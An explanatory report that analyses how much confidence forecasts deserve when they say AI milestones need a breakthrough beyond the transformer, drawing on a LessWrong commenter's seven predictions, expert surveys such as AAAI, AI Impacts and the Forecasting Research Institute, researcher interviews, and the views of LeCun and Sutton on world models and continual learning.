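# Forecasting AI milestones that may need a breakthrough beyond the transformer, and how much confidence such forecasts deserve

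## What these forecasts claim, and the terms they use

Most forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) concern milestones, which are capabilities or uses of AI whose arrival somebody could in principle judge, such as a program that proves research-level theorems. Forecasters usually predict when a milestone will be reached. Some instead predict that present methods will never reach it, however long people work on them, and that it requires a discovery nobody has made yet. A natural point of comparison for such a discovery is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are built on it.

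This report uses one list of such predictions as a running example. Around the start of 2024, the researcher Jessica Taylor posted *2023 in AI predictions*, a collection of other people's forecasts, on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post named seven milestones and predicted that none would happen without "a breakthrough substantially more significant than the invention of transformers". The commenter gave each prediction a confidence, meaning the probability that it was true, ranging from 80% down to 55%. Whether the commenter is right depends a good deal on what counts as a breakthrough, and therefore on what the present methods are.

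### The transformer

A language model takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Before 2017, the usual designs processed tokens one at a time, in order, and kept a running summary. The summary tended to lose information about words from far back. Each step also depended on the result of the one before it, so these designs made poor use of chips built to do many calculations at once.

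Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues dropped the running summary in "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer. Their network can, as Contrary Research's *AI Acceleration* describes it, "retain a holistic perspective of a document". It does this through an operation called attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process one token, it multiplies that token's query, entry by entry, with the key of each token in view and adds up the products. A large sum marks the other token as relevant. The network then scales the sums, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d standing for the length of a key, the whole operation is

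attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In "the bridge that the army built in 1943 collapsed", the network can link "collapsed" directly to "bridge", seven words back, with no summary in between. A full model stacks many such layers, alternating them with layers that work on each token separately. During training a whole passage can go through at once. The price is that every token needs comparing with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons.

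This is a demanding standard. The 2017 paper received more than 140,000 scientific citations in its first seven years, according to OODA Loop's *A Powerful AI Breakthrough Is About to Transform the World*, which also described uses from robot taxis to protein design. The standard is also vague, because the commenter did not specify whether "more significant" refers to scientific influence, efficiency gains or new abilities, and an advance could beat the transformer on one of these but not the others.

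### How developers make a current model

The transformer is only the wiring. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind on what might follow human-level AI, describe the current paradigm as a whole recipe: developers pretrain large transformers on large bodies of human-generated data, tune them in several stages, and then release them with frozen parameters. (Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the network. They hold everything it has learned.)

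In pretraining, the model processes text that can run to trillions of tokens. At each position it gives some probability p to the token that came next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty −log p. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The model learns grammar, facts and arithmetic without anyone programming them in, to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

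Tuning makes the pretrained model useful. Developers first show the model examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a scoring procedure (human ratings, another model, or an automatic check such as running the code) rewards the better attempts. Training makes the rewarded kinds of behavior more likely. Tuning used to add only modestly to the computing power used for general pretraining, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages, often made up of reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to match and overtake pretraining in computing power.

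Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. The model may first write out a long chain of reasoning, produce many attempts and search among them, or look up documents and call other software. None of this changes the weights, so a user's correction is lost once the conversation is no longer part of the model's input.

The balance of this recipe has shifted since the commenter wrote, and an example from the same thread suggests how much that can matter. In 2023 Taylor set the puzzle of writing a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. Taylor thought that models might solve that exact prompt by July 2025, but that they would probably still fail at a similar one that people find easy. In a later review, *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked the forecast false and blamed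 the error on underestimating progress, "especially from reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Few people would consider reasoning models a bigger invention than the transformer, but they were enough to make this forecast wrong.

### Three meanings of "new paradigm"

When people predict a new paradigm, they may have any of three changes in mind.

A new architecture changes how the parts of the network are connected. In Mamba and S4, for example, computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in a standard transformer it grows with the square of the length. A developer could pretrain, tune and freeze a Mamba model exactly as they would a transformer.

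A new way of training can keep the transformer and change what it learns from or how it learns. For example, developers might start with reinforcement learning instead of the imitation of human text. These changes vary in size, and replacing Adam, the standard rule for adjusting weights, is a real change in training but hardly a new paradigm. In October 2024 Jack Gallagher bet that most developers would stop using Adam within a year. Taylor's review scored the bet partially correct, since a rival rule called Muon had become popular and the developers of two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, had used it.

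A new way of learning would let the weights keep changing while people use the system. This is usually called continual learning, and the standard obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. One forecaster in Taylor's 2025 collection predicted that within six months a line of research on continual learning would produce a small model about as good as GPT-4 that constantly updated its weights and had effectively no context limit. Taylor marked this prediction false as well.

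The three need not occur together. A transformer could in principle keep learning while in use, and a new architecture could stop learning after training, as current models do. The commenter's wording covers all three if the advance is big enough.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts differently. They count a missing ingredient as an evolution if a large research community is already pursuing it on frontier-scale models. Examples include near-unlimited context, continual learning, and training agents to make robust decisions in interactive settings. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, "completely novel architectures or optimization procedures", which they think are nearly impossible to predict. Their candidates include brain-like chips with spiking neurons, analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning.

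DeepMind therefore counts continual learning, which many people would call a new paradigm, as an evolution. Its distinction seems to depend more on what researchers are already working on than on how much a change would achieve, and it is applied inconsistently. Explicit world models (internal simulations of how an environment behaves) appear among the possible shifts, but internal world models appear shortly afterwards in the discussion of evolutions, alongside Mamba and S4, which don't use the transformer's attention. An evolution could still be a larger advance than the transformer was. A judge could not settle the commenter's predictions just by using DeepMind's categories.

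Genewein and colleagues also write of a "relatively broad consensus" that the recipe as it stands will not reach human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is a weaker view than the commenter's. They hold that some of the evolutions will be necessary, but leave open whether anything on the scale of the transformer is. Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Bear Case*, expecting that no currently known avenue of progress is sufficient for AGI, but unlike the commenter does not say how large the missing advance must be.

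### The seven predictions

In the commenter's order, these are the milestones that will not arrive without the breakthrough, each with the confidence attached:

1. AI invents new things in science and technology roughly the way humans do, and not through narrow training or design for one subtask. The commenter's example of the narrow kind is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. (80%)
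2. Corporate executives routinely use AI to make strategic decisions, as a full-fledged adviser and not as "a glorified search engine". (75%)
3. Politicians do the same. (72%)
4. AI learns to drive from a human driving teacher, in about as many lessons as a person takes, without causing accidents that the teacher fails to prevent, and with no additional driving data or design specific to driving. (67%)
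5. AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students, after training on a body of mathematics comparable in size to the number of problems a contestant sees in a lifetime. (65%)
6. AI plays superhuman Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, after training on about as many games as human players play, with games against itself included in the count, and while facing similar incentives to protect its reputation. (60%)
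7. AI does the same in Go. (55%)

Each percentage is the commenter's confidence that a milestone will not come without the breakthrough (a necessity claim), not the probability that the milestone will never come. The commenter gave the first prediction 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that, without such a breakthrough, AI will still invent as people do. As probabilities, the seven figures add up to 4.74, so the commenter expected about two of the predictions to fail.

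The last four depend more on a limit on data than on the skill itself. DeepMind's programs had beaten the best human Go players years before, after playing millions of games against themselves. The commenter doubted that a system could reach that level on human-scale data, roughly the amount of experience a person has when learning the same thing. It isn't obvious how to apply that limit to a language model. The Olympiad prediction restricts the "math training corpus", which might permit unlimited training data on every other subject. Similarly, a model given no driving lessons may still have been trained on many web pages about driving, and only a strict judge would count those pages toward the limit.

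### Dated forecasts and necessity claims

Most of the forecasts that Taylor collected have a deadline, so they can be checked when the date arrives. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, for instance, imagined giving five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* to a language model of 2030 and to the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego. He gave a 50% probability that the model would prove a larger fraction than the median faculty member, and prove them faster than the median time. Others in the collection forecast that AI would be better at research than the best human scientists by 2035, many with a probability of 50% or more and some with 90% or more.

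A necessity claim concerns the order in which a milestone and a breakthrough occur, and it gives no date for either. If M is the time the milestone arrives and B is the time of the breakthrough, where either may be "never", the claim is false exactly when M is earlier than B. A dated forecast, such as M ≤ 2030, concerns only M.

A necessity claim on its own therefore implies nothing about how soon the milestone will come. AI could invent as humans do by 2030 either before any breakthrough, which the commenter's 80% limits to a 20% chance at most, or after a breakthrough that comes by 2030. If q is the probability of a breakthrough by then, the milestone's probability is at most 20% + q. That limit is 25% if q is 5%, but if q is 70% it is 90%, which rules out very little. Opinions about new paradigms do vary this widely. In Taylor's 2025 collection, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses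 "probably 5 to 25 years" until the next one, while Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, expects no new trends even in 2035 beyond transformers, scaled-up pretraining, reasoning and more kinds of input and output.

Resolution, the decision on whether a forecast came true, is also less simple without a date.

| What happens | Effect on the necessity claim |
|---|---|
| The milestone arrives, with all its conditions met, and no breakthrough has come first | Refutes it |
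| A breakthrough comes, and the milestone arrives only afterwards | Supports it |
| Anything else: the milestone has not arrived, or has arrived without one of its conditions | Leaves it open |

The middle row says "supports" rather than "proves" because "will not happen without" can mean either that the breakthrough will come first or that the milestone needs it. A milestone that follows a breakthrough makes the prediction true in the first sense but is only evidence for it in the second, since older methods might have reached the same milestone a few years later.

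The Olympiad has already produced an example for the bottom row. In the summer of 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the contest's six problems, just enough for gold, according to the research group Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). This would have disproved a forecast that AI would not win gold by 2025. It did not prove the commenter wrong, because language models train on far more mathematics than any contestant sees, and the result doesn't show what a model could do with only a contestant's share.

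A claim can also remain unresolved because nobody attempts the task. In the same thread, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Taylor for something language models would not do soon. Taylor proposed finishing the video game *Ocarina of Time* with less than 100 hours of play on Zelda games and no walkthroughs, and thought it would probably not happen by 2033. Christiano expected it sooner, but noted that a fair test might require training a new model with all data about the games removed, for no obvious economic return. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the exchange in the newsletter *AI #45* at the start of January 2024, declined to set up a prediction market on it, largely for that reason. The commenter's Diplomacy and Go predictions have the same weakness, because years without a superhuman player trained on human-scale data would be weak evidence if no laboratory had tried to build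 one.

A dated forecast at least prompts people to check it at its deadline. Taylor sets email reminders and reviews "predictions whose date has expired". The seven predictions have no dates, and the 2025 review does not include them.

For the top row, it is hard to decide that no breakthrough has occurred. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, meaning that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls to a third. They attribute this largely to many small changes rather than a few advances like the transformer. Over five years, that rate would improve efficiency by a factor of about 240. If a milestone arrived this way, without any single breakthrough, the commenter's prediction would have failed as worded, because it referred to "a breakthrough" in the singular. That would be true even if the small changes together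 had contributed more than the transformer did.

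## Surveys: do researchers think current methods will suffice?

Most surveys of AI researchers ask when a milestone will arrive, not whether it will require a breakthrough. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, comes closer to addressing the second question.

### A vote on scaling up

In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by 24 experienced researchers whom its president, Francesca Rossi, had selected. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

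The 76% looks much like the commenter's 80%, but it is a share of people, while the commenter gave a probability that one claim is true. Someone who sees a 35% chance of success counts toward the 76% just as much as someone who sees a 1% chance, so the figure doesn't show how strongly people doubt.

The wording also allows researchers with only mild doubts to answer "very unlikely". Scaling up an approach means giving it more computing power, more data and larger networks. A researcher who expected AGI from transformers with continual learning and a few years of ordinary engineering could answer "very unlikely", because that is more than scaling up. So could a researcher who thought the field had to start again from nothing, but only this second researcher clearly agrees with the commenter. The 76% therefore fits the weaker view of Genewein and colleagues at least as well as it fits the commenter's.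 The Decoder's headline dropped "scaling up", which turned doubt about making present systems larger into doubt about language models altogether.

Other answers in the survey suggest what respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. It is unclear what half of a reasoning system would be, but these respondents seem to expect a good part of what is missing to come from an approach that researchers have pursued since the 1950s. No one knows whether combining it with neural networks would be a bigger advance than the transformer.

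Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. They could choose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (AI that learns through a body, usually a robot), where AAAI itself warned of self-selection bias. If the AGI theme drew a share somewhere in that range, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people. Corporate researchers are closest to the largest models, but there were so few of them that the total could have been 76% whether all or none of them were doubters.

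The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when reasoning models were new, and "current approaches" now means something different. Language models have since reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow within 88 hours. Neither achievement is AGI, so the doubters may yet be right. But if AGI does come from today's methods, they could fairly reply that they never took "scaling up" to include so much reinforcement learning.

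### Dates, and how AI Impacts calculates them

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers about when they expect AI milestones to be reached. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 round, which had 738 participants, and the 2023 round, which had 2,778. All the 2023 participants had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues.

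The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

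Either way, each person provides three points on a curve that shows the probability rising over time. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the three points, using a standard family called the gamma distribution, and then average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to arrival by year t, the group's curve is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. That date need not be anybody's opinion. If half the respondents gave an 80% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 20%, the average would be 50% by 2047, although no one had said so.

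*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. The choice of a gamma curve matters particularly for claims that a breakthrough is necessary, because every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that the milestone will never arrive, because it needs a discovery that nobody will make. The researcher can express this only through low probabilities or distant dates, and the fitted curve then represents the chance of no arrival as a chance of very late arrival.

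The table shows the years when the average curve reached 50% in each of three survey rounds. "Every occupation" refers to a separate question about when machines could carry out any human occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date for AI being able to do every task moved earlier by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The change in the sample probably doesn't explain the jump, since researchers from the four newly included venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Those models were transformers trained on more data with more computing power, so the jump suggests that many researchers had gained confidence in existing methods. But it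 wasn't a careful recalculation, since the expected dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both of the last two surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

The two columns are harder to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents in 2023 put the occupations milestone 69 years after the tasks milestone. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would adopt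 the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. That mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes the occupations question as requiring "economic deployment", although the question's wording ruled that out.

Even for a single milestone, the format of the question matters a great deal. People given fixed probabilities gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 17 years, while for people given fixed years the figure was 34 years. AI Impacts assigned people to the formats at random, so the difference comes from the format. In the paper's earlier preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know which format is more accurate, so the 2047 date gives the two equal weight.

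### Two results closer to the seven predictions

One of the narrower tasks in AI Impacts' survey, beating humans at Go after playing only as many games as they have, is nearly the same as the commenter's seventh milestone. AI Impacts called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, so the forecasts don't depend on whether anyone tries. In 2023, respondents on average gave 33 of the 39 tasks, including the Go task, at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033.

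The commenter gave a 55% chance to the claim that this will not happen without a breakthrough. The two forecasts hardly conflict. As with the first prediction, a breakthrough could come soon and the milestone could follow, so someone could accept both forecasts while giving a breakthrough by 2033 only a 5% chance (45% + 5% = 50%). The survey would contradict the commenter only if its respondents had also ruled out a breakthrough, which nobody asked them about.

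In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate how much progress the field would have lost over the previous decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least.

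This is weak evidence against the view that progress depends on rare ideas. The answers varied widely, all five inputs seemed to matter, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question. Half of a decade's algorithmic progress might also still include the transformer, so someone who thinks one idea was decisive could give a high or a low answer, depending on which half they imagined losing.

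### Whether and when

In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks separate questions about whether a milestone will arrive and when. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute also puts the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

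The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

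The median expert gave an 80% chance. The median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so they don't mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does arrive gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people. The remaining 20% covers every way in which the panel might fail to agree by 2100 that AGI exists, including a missing breakthrough, a ban, a war, or a long argument about the definition.

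The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' date for "every task", even though the panel's milestone is easier in most respects and its forecast came after two and a half more years of progress. The milestone leaves out physical work, allows a tenth of the tasks in each occupation to go undone, and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person. The date may be later partly because a majority of panelists has to recognize the system, and partly because policy experts and economists see more obstacles than machine learning researchers do. The choice of respondents and wording appears to affect these dates at least as much as the content of the milestone does. The institute's descriptions of the milestone also differ. A footnote to the same post says the AGI question is about beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than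 reaching the 90th percentile.

A self-selected group can give a very different answer again. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which invites anyone to submit predictions, reports that the previous year's participants had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. People who volunteer to forecast AI presumably include many who already expect it to move fast.

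Forecast dates can also become outdated quickly. The panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. For 80% success on software tasks, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The wave also included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is much closer to the commenter's subject than any date, but the institute's summary of the results omits the answers.

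### A question that looked like a probability

In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel to predict a share of people, but reported the answers as probabilities. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for reality (quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...*, 2025). The first version of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers as the chances of the scenarios, including 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

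Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid, and that everyone will recognize it if it is. That panelist expects, on average, 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Suppose another is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 49% of colleagues to choose "moderate", 28% "slow" and 23% "rapid". Both give 23%, but the second sees no chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice. A panel made up entirely of either type could have produced the institute's figure. After critics pointed this out, and a forum user called titotal published a full explanation, the institute corrected both its report and the post.

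The forum post's main complaint, however, was that even the slow scenario described AGI or something close to it, so people who expected less had no option that matched their view. That may be overstated, since part of the slow scenario concerns factory machines that do repetitive work requiring "little adaptability", which is far short of AGI. Still, respondents had to choose the best match from a short list, and the percentages alone don't show how well their choice matched what they expected.

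The panel's AGI question also depends on what panelists will say in the future, but it avoids the first problem because panelists estimate the probability that more than half will agree, which will either happen or not.

### What researchers say when they can explain themselves

Interviews provide less numerical data than surveys but more of the reasoning behind researchers' views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews were about whether AI could come to automate AI research, and one theme was whether there is already a clear path to that or large obstacles remain. One company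 scientist described the alternative to steady progress as a "quantum leap".

Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions. One professor described automated research as a huge search through the choices that affect a model's performance, such as how to train it, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

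This matters for the AAAI survey because two-thirds of its respondents were academics. If it had included as many company researchers as academics, the 76% would probably have been lower, though 25 interviews are too few to estimate by how much. It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and they may have seen systems that outsiders had not. But companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and companies need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion (AI that builds better AI, at an accelerating pace) can be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

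The most specific disagreement was about research ideas. Fifteen participants, both optimists and skeptics, distinguished carrying out research from thinking of what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce "groundbreaking paradigm shifting ideas", partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. The student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Two others thought the hard part was judging ideas, since a model can already generate as many as anyone wants. One company scientist thought the key threshold was a model's ability to rank its own answers, which models could not do "until relatively recently".

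These views matter because a necessity claim depends on the order of events. If systems built with current methods can automate most research, they might find the next breakthrough themselves. If an AI did that in roughly the way a human scientist would, the commenter's first prediction would be false, because AI would have invented something important before the breakthrough existed. The skeptics think current systems can't take this step.

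The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found some participants by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who consider the topic silly were probably less likely to accept. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts into positions such as "clear path" and "major obstacles", so the boundary between these positions depends partly on how Claude classified the transcripts.

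### What a survey can establish about a breakthrough

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, and a large majority against scaling alone is some reason to doubt that it will work, because respondents know which problems they have struggled to solve. But Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. To know that a breakthrough is necessary, a researcher would have to know that no route through existing methods will work, including routes nobody has tried. A researcher who says "I can't see how to get there from here" is describing the routes they know. The same researchers estimated that a Millennium Prize problem like the fluid-flow one would take 27 years to reach even odds of being solved, and it was solved in under three.

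Researchers' policy preferences are an even less direct guide to whether they think current methods will suffice. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of them may expect current methods to reach general intelligence, but others may think that systems well short of it are dangerous enough to justify slowing or stopping.

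A survey could better measure whether researchers think a breakthrough is necessary by asking for two probabilities: the chance of a milestone by 2040 if no advance larger than the transformer occurs first, and the chance if one occurs soon. Someone who thinks such an advance is necessary should put the first near zero. Someone who only expects slow progress might give two fairly low probabilities with a small gap between them. Forecasters can answer conditional questions like these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

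Respondents would still need to agree on what counts as larger than the transformer. Better wording also wouldn't remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Respondents' reasons are easier to examine than the percentages. For example, the PhD student's claim that models learn the typical and miss the exceptional is about how these networks work, so whether it is right doesn't depend on how many researchers share it.

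## Arguments from how transformers work

The PhD student's claim belongs to a family of arguments that begin with how the machine works and end with what it will never do. Nearly all of them need three premises:

1. The milestone requires some ability, A.
2. The current paradigm cannot supply A.
3. No modest extension of the current paradigm can supply A, where "modest" means anything smaller than the breakthrough in question.

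The premises imply the necessity claim, but small doubts about them add up. Someone who is 90% confident in each premise, assuming the ones before it, can be only 73% confident in the conclusion on this basis (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Reaching the commenter's 80% this way takes about 93% confidence in each premise. The commenter could also get close to 80% by suspecting that several abilities are missing. If there were three independent arguments, each about a different ability and each with a 40% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound would be 78%. The arguments probably aren't independent, though, because one extension could supply several abilities.

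Whether a milestone requires ability A depends on its wording. If a machine only has to produce a result, it may find a way to do so without A. Some of the seven predictions rule this out by making the ability part of the milestone, for example by requiring the AI to learn to drive in about as many lessons as a person takes.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build world models. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on October 12, 2026, that no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He accepted that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where he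 thinks sequences are predictable.

LeCun's examples are decent evidence that present systems lack something, but much weaker evidence that the missing part must be bigger than the transformer. V-JEPA 2, a world model that he and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, is itself made of transformers. They learn to predict abstract representations of missing parts of a video instead of words. By the distinctions drawn earlier, this is a new way of training that leaves the architecture largely unchanged.

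### Learning that continues after training

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the missing ability is continual learning. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation that it has to keep revising, and a system with frozen weights can't do this. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

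He went further in a speech on July 17, 2026, reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026). He said that models trained mainly on human data have no goals or reward signal, so they can't judge their own behavior, and that this paradigm can't generate new knowledge. He offered DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaProof as examples of a better approach, learning from experience. AlphaProof is an awkward example, because DeepMind built it by combining a pretrained language model with the reinforcement learning method behind its Go programs. His complaint about missing rewards also applies more to pretraining than to training as a whole, since developers now spend a large share of their computing power on rewarding models for results.

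Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK ("options and knowledge"). The agent sets itself small problems, learns a skill for solving each one, and builds a model of what each skill leads to, so that it can plan in large steps. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), Sutton conceded two days after the speech that nobody can build OaK yet and said that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 more years.

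Several people who helped build the current paradigm have voiced related doubts. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people do. He expected current methods to improve for a while and then stall, and thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026 and complained that a model has no good way to update what it knows after it fails at something. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that same month that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, perhaps including continual learning, and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. His view is compatible with the commenter's but doesn't imply it, because an advance only as big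 as the transformer could meet his description, while the commenter requires a substantially bigger one.

How much a frozen model misses depends on what developers put around it. They have three main ways of making up for frozen weights.

The simplest is a longer context, since models can pick up a new notation or a house style from a few pages of examples in the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a real limit on the input. Someone reading for eight hours at 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, so a window of that size holds less than two days of reading and could not hold a new employee's first year.

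External memory gets around the size limit. The system saves notes to a file or database, then later searches them and copies the relevant ones into the input. This works well for facts, such as a client's preferences or the reason a project failed. It works less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognizing a fault from a slight change in an engine's sound. The search can also miss the right note when an old lesson applies to a problem that looks quite different.

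Developers can also change the weights by training the model further on records of its own work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a leading company does something like this, updating its model every day with data that the previous day's version produced. The scenario presents this as something a well-funded laboratory would get working in the course of its research. Obstacles include catastrophic forgetting, the cost of keeping separate weights for every customer, and the risk that a model learns its users' mistakes.

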